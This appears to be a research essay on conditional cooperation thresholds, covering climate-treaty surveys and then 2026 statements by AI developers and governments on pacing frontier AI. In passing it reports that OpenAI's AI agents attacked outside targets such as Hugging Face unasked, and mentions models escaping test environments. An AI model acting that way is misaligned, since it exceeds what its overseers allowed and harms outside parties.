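| Who checks compliance | An independent commission | Each government |
| Penalty for missing the target | Low | None |

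Someone who picks Agreement A might like the number of countries, the independent commission or the penalty, and one choice cannot show which. But each person judged four pairs, so the researchers had about 68,000 agreements to compare. The agreements with 160 countries had the same mix of costs, penalties and other features as those with 20, so if people chose the 160-country agreements more often, the number of countries must be the reason.

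Raising the number of countries from 20 to 80 increased the chance that people chose an agreement by 9 percentage points, and raising it from 20 to 160 increased it by 15 points. The Stanford news release *A new approach to making climate treaties work* (Jordan, 2013) gives about 15 points for the move to 80 countries, but the detailed results give that figure for the move to 160. Since people picked exactly one agreement from every pair, they chose 50 per cent of agreements overall. This implies that they chose about 42 per cent of agreements with 20 countries, 51 per cent with 80, and 57 per cent with 160.

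Each additional country from 20 to 80 raised support about twice as much as each of the next 80. Cost had a larger effect than the number of countries. Doubling the cost from 0.5 to 1 per cent of national income, or from about $53 to $107 a month for an American household, reduced support by 10 points, roughly cancelling the gain from having 80 countries instead of 20.

Bechtel and Scheve also gave respondents a short version of the contribution table. Each person said how much of a gift card they would give to another winner if that winner gave them 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100, with every gift doubled. People whose gifts rose more steeply than the median were almost twice as sensitive to the number of countries in an agreement. This is some of the best evidence that contribution tables measure something relevant to treaties, but it isn't conclusive, because people who respond strongly to any number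 they see would do so in both tasks.

People also had practical reasons to prefer broad participation. Increasing participation from 20 to 160 countries raised support by 20 points among people who strongly favoured climate cooperation, but by only 9 points among the rest. Those who most wanted lower emissions presumably cared more about whether the agreement would work.

These results don't give anyone's threshold, because people had to choose one of the two agreements even if they would reject both or accept either. The same survey also asked how likely people were to vote for each agreement on a scale from 1 to 10, which is a better basis for thresholds. The share above the midpoint at 20, 80 and 160 countries would provide three points on Granovetter's curve F(x). Jordan reports that changes in design raised American support from 29 to 47 per cent, and turned a minority into a majority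 in the other three countries. But several features changed at once, so these increases don't show how many countries the additional supporters needed to take part.

### Whether people want their own country to match others

Someone may prefer a treaty with many members and still want their own country to act without one. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, looked for this pattern by reanalysing several surveys. In a 2009 survey, people in the United States and 12 European countries chose between doing as much as possible about climate change "even if others do less" and doing only as much as others did. On average, 79 per cent wanted to do as much as possible, from 61 per cent in Turkey to 92 per cent in Portugal.

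Two other sets of surveys gave similar results:

| Preferred policy for one's own country | 16 countries, World Bank poll | United States, average of nine surveys |
|---|---|---|
| Act whatever others do | 86% | 80% |
| Don't act, whatever others do | 4% | 7% |
| Act only if others do | 8% | 13% |
| Act only if others don't | 3% | Not offered |

The 13 per cent of Americans who set a condition differed on which countries had to take part. About 4 per cent of Americans wanted other industrial countries to cut emissions, and 9 per cent wanted developing countries such as China and India to do so as well.

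Tingley and Tomz concluded that the public has little enthusiasm for matching what other countries do, but their own survey suggests that simple questions understate that enthusiasm. They asked 708 American adults what the United States should do if most other countries greatly or slightly increased their use of fossil fuels, kept it the same, or slightly or greatly reduced it. Answers ranged from −100 (a large American increase) to 100 (a large American cut). The average was 53 when other countries changed nothing, 64 when they made small cuts and above 70 when they made large ones, but it did not fall when they increased their use.

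Among individual respondents, 55 per cent gave the same answer whatever others did. Another 23 per cent consistently wanted the United States to do more as others did more, and 5 per cent wanted the opposite. Most of the remaining 17 per cent had U-shaped schedules. They wanted larger cuts both when others cut emissions and when others increased them, perhaps to reward the cuts and compensate for the increases.

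The 55 per cent who never changed their answer may include some hidden conditional cooperators. About 35 per cent of the whole sample chose a large cut, the top of the scale, in every scenario, so they could not ask for more when others did more. Someone who would cut emissions by a tenth alone and by half alongside others would also count as unconditional in a survey that asks only whether to act. The sample was unusually liberal, though Republicans were slightly more likely than Democrats to want to follow other countries.

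These results can be reconciled with those of Bechtel and Scheve. Suppose that 23 per cent of people always choose the agreement with more countries, and everyone else ignores the number of countries. Moving from 20 countries to 80 would then raise support by about 8 percentage points, and moving from 20 to 160 would raise it by about 15. Bechtel and Scheve found increases of 9 and 15. The close fit is partly luck, since the surveys used different people and questions, but it shows that a conjoint survey can find a substantial average effect even when most people don't respond to participation.

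People may also prefer to respond to free riders without reducing their own effort. Tingley and Tomz found considerable support for economic sanctions against polluting countries and for shaming them in international forums, especially if those countries were breaking a treaty. Someone with this preference would appear unconditional on a threshold question about emissions, even though they want their government to react.

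### How far news about other countries changes minds

If support were strongly conditional, bad news about other countries should reduce it. *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer, 2019) tested this with about 3,000 people in China and 3,000 in the United States. Randomly assigned groups saw different information about coal use at home and abroad, then everyone chose between pairs of climate agreements.

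Chinese and American respondents preferred agreements with more members, and Americans particularly wanted China to be one of them. Information about coal use had much less effect. Chinese respondents hardly reacted to it, although most of them had misread the chart of China's own coal use. Americans who learned that others were burning more coal became, if anything, less sensitive to the cost of an agreement, which suggests that a few wanted to compensate for the extra coal use.

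Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer regard this as reassuring for the 2015 Paris Agreement, under which each country sets its own target. However, news that Britain was burning more coal lowered support for the most popular agreement by 12 percentage points. Support stayed above 75 per cent, but the same drop would matter a great deal for a less popular treaty. Coal was also a favourable case for acting alone, because burning less of it cleans the local air whatever other countries do.

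Other experiments have produced conflicting results. *Conditionality and the Politics of Climate Change* (Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger, 2023) describes a four-country experiment in which Scandinavians cared about reciprocity and North Americans mostly did not. In another experiment, some American adults were conditional cooperators, but almost no students or Chinese respondents were. Bernauer and Gampfer (2015) found that support for acting alone was fairly robust.

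In *Improving public support for climate action through multilateralism*, Bechtel, Scheve and van Lieshout (2022) asked 6,000 people in France, Germany and Britain whether they approved of a carbon tax in their own country. When the question mentioned only that country, 53 per cent approved. When it said that other major economies would introduce one too, 59 per cent did. If these results are read as thresholds, about 53 per cent of people would approve without other countries taking part, a further 6 per cent would approve only if the other major economies did, and 41 per cent would not approve even then. The share who needed others to take part would be larger than 6 per cent if some people approved of the tax only when their country acted alone.

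In a conjoint survey that also included Americans, the same researchers varied what a climate policy would cost households at home and abroad. Raising the domestic cost from very low to very high reduced support by 25 points if other countries paid very little, and by 21 points if they paid a great deal. People also gave extra support to policies that cost both sides exactly the same. Other countries' efforts therefore made sacrifice more acceptable, but this effect was small compared with the effect of domestic cost.

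Tam, Ohnuma and colleagues (*They reduce, we reduce*, 2025) surveyed 4,000 people in China, India, Japan and the United States. Those who thought other countries were making a serious effort were more supportive of climate policies at home (summarised in Scimex's *Seeing other countries making an effort on climate policy makes people more*). The link was weaker among people who felt personally obliged to act. *The social dilemma of climate policy* describes a similar pattern among 604 Germans and Americans, who were reluctant to endorse a policy at home if they believed people in the other country opposed it. Neither survey assigned beliefs at random, so people's tendency to assume that others share their views (false consensus) could explain part of both results.

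### A condition on the last part of the effort

Aklin, Buntaine and Mildenberger offer a possible explanation for the conflicting results. In October 2021 they surveyed more than 10,000 people in ten high-emitting countries. Respondents read that countries would need to cut emissions by 30 per cent on average by 2030, then chose between pairs of pledges their own government could make. For example, the government might pledge to cut emissions by 20 per cent regardless of what other countries did, and by a further 10 per cent if others agreed to the same.

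When the total pledge was below 30 per cent, people preferred it without conditions. When it was higher, making the last 10 per cent conditional raised support by around 5 points. Many people seem willing to do what they see as their country's share regardless of what other countries do, and to set conditions only on doing more. Preferences may have changed at 30 per cent because the researchers had told everyone that this was the necessary average.

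If this is right, public support will usually look unconditional when the question is whether a country would "act" alone, and will look conditional when the question is about a very ambitious treaty. The threshold depends on the size of the commitment, just as the threshold in a contribution table depends on how many tokens count as taking part.

The same researchers tested whether a conditional pledge by one country encourages people in another. Respondents first said how large a cut their own country should promise. They then learned that a foreign country had pledged a similar amount, sometimes conditionally, and answered again. Only an unconditional pledge above the respondent's own figure made people more ambitious, and only slightly. When the foreign country matched their figure but made the last 10 points conditional, they became less ambitious than when it matched the figure unconditionally.

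### Who pays at home

Aklin and Mildenberger (2020) argued in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* that researchers had focused on the wrong problem. In their view, countries adopt or reject climate policies mainly because of domestic conflict between those who would gain and those who would lose. A coal company, for example, fights a carbon tax whether or not the neighbouring country has one. Bechtel, Genovese and Scheve (2017), in *Interests, Norms, and Support for the Provision of Global Public Goods*, found evidence of such conflict in public opinion. Support for climate cooperation was 7 percentage points lower among people who worked in polluting industries than among others, although social norms also influenced support.

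In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) reply to Aklin and Mildenberger, whose argument they say has two steps. If free riding were the main obstacle, countries should match one another's policies and do nothing until a formal agreement limits free riding. Aklin and Mildenberger argue that countries do neither.

But simple models of free riding don't predict matching. A selfish player in the Zurich game gives nothing, however much the others give. The economists Barrett and Stavins argued in 2003 that a selfish country might even do less as others do more, because the remaining damage from climate change is smaller. So a lack of matching is evidence against conditional cooperation, but countries could still be free riding. Free riding is a weaker explanation for why countries cut emissions without a binding agreement, unless cleaner air or new industries make some cuts worthwhile for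 the country that makes them.

Domestic conflict and waiting for others can also occur together. In a hypothetical parliament of 100 members, a climate treaty needs 51 votes to pass.

| Members who would vote for the treaty | Before the election | If green parties gain seats | If green parties lose seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whatever others do | 40 | 52 | 34 |
| Only if the main trading partners join | 15 | 8 | 13 |
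| Never | 45 | 40 | 53 |
| The country joins | Only if its partners do | In any case | In no case |

Before the election, the country behaves like a conditional cooperator, although 85 of its 100 legislators ignore what other countries do. After the election, it either cooperates regardless of what others do (a threshold of zero) or never cooperates (no threshold), even though nothing abroad has changed. Small minorities of conditional cooperators in surveys may therefore decide the outcome where opinion is evenly divided, as it was on the carbon tax. A government's threshold may also last only until the next election.

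### People who negotiate and advise

There is much less evidence about the people who make these decisions. For *The role of self-interest in elite bargaining*, LeVeck, Hughes and colleagues (2014) recruited 102 policy and business leaders with an average of 21 years' experience in international diplomacy or strategy. The leaders played the ultimatum game, in which rejecting an offer leaves both players with nothing. Two of the researchers, Hafner-Burton and Victor, have run several experiments with such people.

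Professionals rejected low offers more often than students and members of the public did, even though any offer above zero was better than nothing. More experienced professionals tended to demand more. If professionals bargain over treaties in the same way, they may hold out for a fair contribution from others in cases where voters would go ahead. But this is only a hint that officials have higher thresholds, because dividing a fixed sum is a different task from joining a common effort.

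Officials' temperament also seems to affect how many partners they want. In *Decision Maker Preferences for International Legal Cooperation*, Hafner-Burton, LeVeck and colleagues (2014) asked 92 members of the American policy elite and 509 students about trade treaties. People who were more patient or better at anticipating other players' moves tended to prefer treaties with more countries. A new minister could therefore change a country's threshold even if its interests and parliament stayed the same.

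Officials also have to judge which countries' pledges to believe. *Determining the credibility of commitments in international climate policy* (2022), by Victor, Lumkowsky and Dannenberg, draws on the judgements of 829 climate policy experts. The experts had more confidence in pledges from countries with better political institutions, and thought the countries with the boldest pledges were also the most likely to keep them. Officials who think this way are unlikely to give every country's signature equal weight.

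Officials' beliefs about their own voters may also matter. Aklin and colleagues cite evidence that political elites often misjudge public opinion, including on climate policy. A government might insist on a condition because it wrongly thinks voters demand one.

### Conditions that governments have published

Governments sometimes announce their thresholds, which should make them easier to study than those of private citizens. Three well-known examples vary in how much they specify:

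| | US Senate, 1997 | European Union, before and after Copenhagen | Mexico, under the Paris Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who else must act | Developing countries | Other developed countries, and developing countries according to their means | The international community |
| What they must do | Accept new, scheduled limits on emissions | Make comparable cuts or an adequate contribution | Provide a working carbon market, technical cooperation and money |
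| By when | In the same period as the United States | By 2020, by implication | Not stated |
| What would follow | The Senate would drop this objection to signing | A cut of 30% instead of 20% | A cut of 40% instead of 25% |

The Senate's condition, known as the Byrd-Hagel Resolution, did not specify how strict the limits on developing countries' emissions had to be, but anyone could check whether a treaty contained them. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set no such limits, and the United States never ratified it, as the condition implied. The United States might still have stayed out if China and India had accepted limits, because President George W. Bush also objected that the treaty would harm the American economy.

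Before the Copenhagen climate summit of December 2009, the European Union (EU) offered to cut its emissions by 20 per cent by 2020 in any case, and by 30 per cent if others made comparable efforts. It repeated the offer in its formal pledge in 2010. The offer resembles the pledges that the public preferred in the survey by Aklin and colleagues, because it started with a firm commitment and attached a condition to the last 10 percentage points.

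The word "comparable" in the EU's offer was too vague to test. It could mean cutting emissions by the same percentage as the EU, spending the same share of national income on cuts, or reducing emissions per person to the same level, and a country could meet one of these standards but not another. The EU also didn't specify how many countries had to meet the standard or who would decide whether they had. A testable version might have named the United States, Japan, Canada and Australia, and required each to pass a law by the end of 2010 cutting its emissions to at least 20% below their 1990 level.

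The EU kept its target for 2020 at 20 per cent. Other countries' pledges may have fallen below its threshold for moving to 30 per cent, or the outcome may reflect the disagreement among member governments about whether to move. Since the EU itself would judge whether other countries had done enough, it could have refused to move at almost any level of effort on their part.

Conditional pledges have become common. Aklin and colleagues count more than 120 countries whose commitments under the Paris Agreement depend explicitly on money from abroad or on more ambitious policies in other countries. Indonesia, for example, promised to cut emissions by 29 per cent on its own and by up to 40 per cent with international support.

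Many of these conditions are closer to prices than to participation thresholds. A country that needs money to replace its coal plants may not care how many rich countries contribute. Without a stated sum, nobody can tell whether the condition has been met. The country can say that the support was too small, and donors can say that the extra emissions cut was never a serious offer.

The conditions a government publishes may also differ from its real ones. A government may overstate its threshold to make others commit first, as a union member might when answering a survey. Another might never intend to join, but say that it will once everyone else has, because this sounds better than refusing. Aklin and colleagues conclude that conditional pledges mainly appeal to voters at home. They found that when poorer countries made part of a modest pledge conditional on aid, people abroad became less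 willing to send aid.

How governments respond to one another may be more informative. Aklin and colleagues cite research by Rowan, who found that countries made more ambitious Paris pledges when their trading partners adopted more climate policies, but not when those partners pledged more. We would expect this if governments' thresholds depend on other countries' actions rather than their pledges. But trading partners also share circumstances, such as falling solar panel prices, which could lead one country to pass new laws and another to raise its pledge without either responding to the other.

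## What AI developers and governments have said about their conditions

Frontier developers have also published conditions, mostly in 2026, when several companies said AI might need to advance more slowly. Their main worry is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and train their own successors and progress becomes too fast for people to check. A company that slows down alone may lose customers and its technical lead to rivals. It loses much less if the rivals slow down too, so in most of these statements the company asks others to act as well.

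A researcher can code the statements much like the climate pledges, recording what action each one promises, whose participation it requires, how anyone would verify that participation, and whether the promise is binding.

### Two positions in June

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, which Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote for the company in June 2026, comes closest to stating a threshold. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chatbot, expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

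The offer also depends on somebody first building systems to check whether developers around the world have really slowed down. Nobody has built them yet, so rivals can't take up the offer. Anthropic's continued work on new models therefore doesn't show how many rivals it would need.

The offer doesn't give a number either. Elsewhere in the statement, Anthropic adds that a meaningful pause would take several well-resourced companies in more than one country. Imagine that it has five rivals near the frontier, three American and two Chinese. Whether they have met the condition depends on how one reads it:

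| Reading of the condition | Three American rivals slow down | One American and one Chinese rival slow down | All five slow down |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every other developer | Not met | Not met | Met |
| Most other developers | Met | Not met | Met |
| Several developers in more than one country | Not met | Met | Met |

Anthropic accepts that a credible pause would also have to specify what triggers it, what ends it and who settles disputes, but its own offer specifies none of these. Anthropic also uses the word "expect" to describe what it would do, so it could act differently without breaking a promise.

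Verification matters because a pause by others can also give a developer a reason to continue. Anthropic points out that training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever continues in secret could take the lead. A company might therefore be more willing to slow down as others openly join a pause, but more tempted to cheat once they have.

OpenAI took a different position in the same week, arguing in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that democratic governments, rather than any single company, should decide the pace of AI development. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic urges industry coordination to allow for a 'pause' in AI development* presented the two positions as rival approaches.

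OpenAI's request for a law provides little evidence of how many other developers would have to join voluntarily before OpenAI did, because a law would bind all its American competitors at once. The law it proposed also would not have limited the pace of development. A government body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, would test the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

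OpenAI has wanted other countries to take part as well. In another statement that June, it called for an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when needed. In July its chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a forum led by the United States that would make AI technology available to countries and companies that took part and followed its rules (SiliconANGLE, *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards*, 2026). Like the border tax in the student climate negotiations, this could lower thresholds by rewarding those who join.

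By September, OpenAI no longer wanted to wait for governments before agreeing on standards. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), who runs OpenAI's global affairs, promised that the company would work with other developers on voluntary standards, with or without government support. He also wrote that it would slow or stop work on any system it could not make safe enough. He still wanted mandatory national rules. If a researcher had coded OpenAI's position in June as "only if governments act", that coding would have been out of date within about three months.

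### A clause that loosens safeguards

Competitors also appear in OpenAI's safety rules, where their bad conduct can reduce what the company requires of itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in its version of April 2025, describes the safeguards that a model needs once it could contribute to severe harm, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. If another developer releases a similarly capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements, provided that it:

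- rigorously confirms what the other developer has done;
- judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
- announces the change publicly;
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

One careless rival is enough to trigger the clause. Suppose safeguards were scored out of 100, and OpenAI and four rivals were all at 90. If a fifth rival released a dangerous model with safeguards at 50, OpenAI could lower its own to 51, provided the other conditions held. If the fifth rival were at 20, OpenAI could go down to 21. The four careful rivals' scores don't affect this limit. OpenAI therefore commits to staying slightly above the least careful rival, whereas conditional cooperators in Zurich mostly gave slightly less than the average of the others.

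OpenAI's clause on safeguards covers only safeguards, so it doesn't show when the company would slow down. It permits OpenAI to respond, but that doesn't mean the company will. An older clause in OpenAI's Charter could have the opposite effect. OpenAI has described it as a promise to help other organisations with safety, instead of racing them, in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence, so another organisation's progress could be a reason for OpenAI to stop competing.

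Neither OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* nor its *Frontier Governance Framework* constrains the company very tightly. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the *Preparedness Framework*. OpenAI uses the separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the legal requirements of California and the European Union.

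### What 1,386 employees asked for

In July, employees of the leading companies published a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The signers included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg.

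None of the signers promised to slow down, so the statement contains no thresholds, but it does contain expectations. The signers wrote that competitive pressure discourages every company and country from slowing down alone, and Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary. Signing for that reason could change what other companies expect without changing anyone's threshold.

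The number of signatures is weak evidence of whether people were waiting for one another. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counted 1,224 signers the day after publication, about 88 per cent of the later total of 1,386. This is probably because the organisers had collected most of the names beforehand. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement almost immediately, but endorsing a request to the government committed neither company to anything.

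### Amodei's plan as a response schedule

On 12 September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, went further and proposed three steps. He gave two reasons for acting now. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a group of OpenAI's AI agents had attacked outside targets, including the AI company Hugging Face, that nobody had asked them to attack. Read as a response schedule, the plan looks like this:

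| Who else takes part | What Anthropic does or supports |
|---|---|
| Nobody | Gives outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access |
| Frontier developers in democracies, with government support | Common safety standards and limits on pace, within the US lead over China |
| China as well | Further limits, as far as both sides can verify them |

The structure resembles the European Union's climate offer, with a firm commitment first and conditions on the rest. Only the first row is specific enough to test. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the evaluators have the same access as Anthropic's risk-assessment teams and can publish their findings without the company's editorial control. Anthropic can remove some confidential material, but the evaluators may say publicly when a removal mattered.

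Letting evaluators in would help a slowdown because other companies could learn from them whether Anthropic was keeping its word, though it does not slow anything down by itself. If every frontier developer in a democracy let evaluators in, these developers would have much of the verification that Anthropic asked for in June, but it would not cover China.

The second row lists a set of companies but no number. According to Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, Amodei wants regulation covering every American frontier developer, alongside voluntary standards. The voluntary standards may need an antitrust waiver, because antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. A company could therefore be willing to slow down with its rivals but stay out for legal reasons, and an observer who ignored the law would overestimate its threshold.

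Amodei also prefers limits that require developers to pass checkpoints tied to what a model can do. For example, a model that can break out of common test environments would need certified evidence about its behaviour before release. He thinks companies could more easily get around limits on computing power or on their internal use of AI.

For the third row, he describes four possible agreements with China. He considers a ban on using AI for biological weapons feasible. He thinks testing before release through a global standards body is possible but hard to enforce. A speed limit on recursive self-improvement, modelled on the nuclear arms treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, is at the edge of what he thinks possible. He doesn't expect a full pause any time soon. Both China and the United States could therefore have a different threshold for each agreement.

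### How the American lead limits the second step

Amodei opposes democracies slowing AI development by more than the lead that American companies have over Chinese ones. He argues that beyond that point, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious security risk. He also thinks an extra year or two for safety research could greatly reduce the danger from AI. Under his limit, companies in democracies could gain the full two years without China if their lead were that long, but with a nine-month lead, even one extra year would require Chinese participation.

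Anthropic's threshold for a slowdown of a given length therefore changes as Chinese developers catch up or fall behind. A coalition of American companies that was enough in September might not be enough the following spring, even if Anthropic's views stayed the same. This is why Amodei's plan includes keeping advanced chips from China. But these controls might make the Chinese government less willing to cooperate on the third step, which the plan also requires.

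In his next essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable. This is in some tension with Anthropic's statement in June that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if others verifiably did so. Better verification and more participants could make a pause feasible, but they would not remove his objection that people would lose the benefits of AI, which is partly why he called a pause undesirable.

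The two texts are easiest to reconcile if Anthropic has separate thresholds for slowing down and for stopping. It seems willing to slow down if enough others do, but its threshold for a long general pause may be very high or may not exist. Amodei adds one exception, which is that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. That condition depends on evidence about the technology and doesn't mention what rivals do.

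The November essay also proposes a law that would limit pace more concretely, by requiring a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, notes that Amodei now answers the worry about China partly by saying that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions. If he is right, protecting that lead was not yet what stopped companies from taking the second step.

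Amodei has a reason to go first on some measures even if nobody has promised to follow. He says he has asked new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then usually become more interested in the practice. In Andreoni and colleagues' norm-change experiment, people who expected to speed up a change were likewise willing to switch earlier. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic's success also encourages rivals to race towards more powerful AI, which could cancel the benefit.

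### Nine hours on 12 September

Three rival leaders endorsed Amodei's first essay on the day he published it. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) gives the times. The last column shows the threshold a researcher would record by simply counting who had already spoken.

| Eastern time | Who spoke | Threshold by counting |
|---|---|---|
| 10 a.m. | Amodei published the essay | 0 |
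| About 11 a.m. | Elon Musk, head of SpaceX and its AI business, wrote "Dario is right" | 1 |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman agreed on the need to pace the frontier | 2 |
| 7 p.m. | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct | 3 |

The last column is almost certainly wrong. Altman had said in an interview the day before that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Lehane's promise to slow down when necessary was three days old. Even earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had written that he expected and hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common (quoted in Sloan 2026, *Pacing consensus*). OpenAI was moving in this direction before Musk said anything, so the count of two is at best a loose upper limit.

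The companies could also have learned one another's views beforehand. Senior people from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had signed the same statement in July, and OpenAI had announced it would work with other developers on standards. If the leaders already knew roughly what the others would say, the order of their messages may reflect little more than when each of them wrote.

Musk's message is the most surprising, because he had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown. In June the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa had told Scientific American that a slowdown had no chance because Musk would never slow down. Something seems to have changed Musk's public position, but Amodei's essay is only one possible cause. The July attack had alarmed people in Washington, an Anthropic researcher had resigned three days earlier with a public warning, and American elections were 51 days away. All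 the companies faced these pressures, so they could have changed position together without influencing one another, as in the example of the factory closures.

Agreeing with Amodei required very little commitment. None of the three messages included a date, a limit or a promise to delay a particular model, and Hassabis said that the details still needed work. Even a leader who would slow down only under a law binding every competitor could have sent any of these messages. The order in which actors joined can at best put a bound on each one's threshold for the action it took, which was posting a message of support.

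### Dissenters and a dare

Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, had disagreed two days before the essay appeared. Parekh shares his view and regards the July attack as growing pains. Huang's position matters because Nvidia supplies most of the industry, even though a slowdown would not require Nvidia to hold back a model of its own.

Other critics supported restraint but doubted the companies would restrain themselves. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, and points out that Anthropic was winning the race while preparing to sell shares to the public. In a companion piece, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, he adds that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He also rejects Amodei's comparison of embedded evaluators with bank supervisors, who have influence because the government can impose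 serious penalties. His objection to counting the evaluators as enforcement is fair, though they may still provide information that rivals need.

David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their statements were an attempt to shape regulation in their own favour or an election-season manoeuvre.

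If the two companies accepted, they would show that each required at most the other's participation. But a refusal would not prove that they were insincere, because each might require Google DeepMind and SpaceX to join, fear that an agreement would break antitrust law, or doubt that the other would keep its word. Sacks's test could therefore identify low thresholds, but it couldn't show whether a company that refused had a high threshold, was pessimistic, or had been bluffing.

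OpenAI has since reported doing part of what he asked. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the company says it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, which put it at some competitive disadvantage. Its threshold for that pause was apparently zero, meaning it did not require other companies to pause too. However, a company that stops briefly to fix its own security problems may still refuse to slow development for a year. In the same statement, Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared rules because a company that holds back alone can fall behind. They did not specify exactly where the first limit should be.

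### What governments have signed and done

Governments have said much less about what they would do in return for action by others. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, dated 29 September, concerns the companies. Amodei describes it as advocating steps like embedded evaluators across the industry. Widespread use of evaluators would make a later slowdown easier to verify, but we cannot infer from the accord's support for them whether the US government would limit the pace of development if China did.

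The United States also took steps that month to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help each side learn what the other is doing, which might change expectations, but it doesn't require either country to slow down. Amodei and Sacks both argue that China's behaviour limits how far America can go, but this is their own reasoning, not an offer from Washington. Beijing did not offer to slow down if American companies did, either. Berkowitz saw no similar movement for restraint in China.

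Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of 9 November, according to The Next Web's article *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The signers promised shared alerts about serious incidents and outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

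We learn more from these signatures than from the messages of 12 September, because signing went beyond agreeing with an essay and some important actors stayed out. If OpenAI and Anthropic knew that Google and Meta would not sign, neither company needed those two to join before making a commitment this weak. If they expected Google to sign, we learn less. It is also unclear why Google stayed out. Google may have wanted the United States to join first, or it may have disliked the text. Hassabis supported pacing in September, but his company did not sign the next safety agreement.

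Governments' domestic actions are sometimes more informative than the agreements they sign. In June, according to Parekh, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days and then restricted access to OpenAI's. It did not wait for China to do the same. The European Union and California likewise apply their safety rules to frontier developers whether or not other governments have similar ones. Some governments therefore already have a threshold of zero for temporary restrictions and safety paperwork, but a lasting limit on how fast their own companies can advance would be a much bigger sacrifice.

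### Coding the statements

The table codes the main commitments and requests.

| Statement | Action | Who else must take part | Verification | Does it bind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | May loosen safeguards | One rival without comparable safeguards | OpenAI confirms the rival's conduct | Company policy, which it can rewrite |
| OpenAI, June | Follow national safety rules | The US government | Government tests and outside audits | Only if Congress passes a law |
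| Anthropic, June | Slow down or pause | Others at or near the frontier | Essential, but systems don't exist | No |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July | Develop tools for pacing | The US government and other countries | Part of what the tools are for | No |
| Lehane, September | Slow or stop if the risk is unacceptable | Nobody | OpenAI's own judgement | Company policy |
| Amodei, first step | Admit evaluators | Nobody | Evaluators can publish | Public promise, since carried out |
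| Amodei, second step | Limit the pace | Developers in democracies, with government support | Embedded evaluators | Not yet |
| Amodei, third step | Limit the pace further | China | Unsolved | Not yet |
| Paris Call, November | Test models and share alerts | No condition reported | Outside testing "where appropriate" | No deadlines |

Some of these entries are debatable. Another researcher might code Lehane's promise as binding, because OpenAI says its framework requires it to stop in such cases. Others might leave out the employees' statement, because the signers were asking the government to act, not making an offer of their own. Two people should therefore code the statements separately and compare their answers before anyone calculates a threshold from them.

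Developers' promises that don't depend on what others do either don't slow development, such as giving evaluators access, or let the company decide when they apply, such as stopping if the risk is unacceptable. The promises that would burden a developer most depend on others acting too, and none specifies how many must do so. Voters in the survey by Aklin and colleagues preferred ambitious climate pledges that likewise depended on others. Developers may set these conditions because they want others to share the burden fairly or because they fear losing their lead. Like governments, they may also publish conditions that they expect nobody to meet.

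## How the thresholds of AI developers and governments could be estimated

Several developers say they would slow down if others did, but they don't say how many others would have to, and most don't say which ones. No published survey, experiment or forecast appears to measure the participation threshold of a frontier developer or a government for an AI safety commitment. The closest research consists of surveys that ask the public or experts related questions, and experiments in which people play a game.

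### What researchers have asked so far

*Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, by Gallego, Kuo and Raviv, comes closest to estimating these thresholds. In the summer of 2024 they surveyed 45,135 adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany, Japan, India and China. Respondents chose between pairs of international AI agreements in which 40, 80, 120 or 160 of the world's 195 countries took part. The agreements also differed in who led the drafting, how they would be enforced and which problem they covered. People preferred broad participation, as Bechtel and Scheve had found for climate treaties. But respondents had to guess whether an agreement among 160 countries included both the United States and China or neither.

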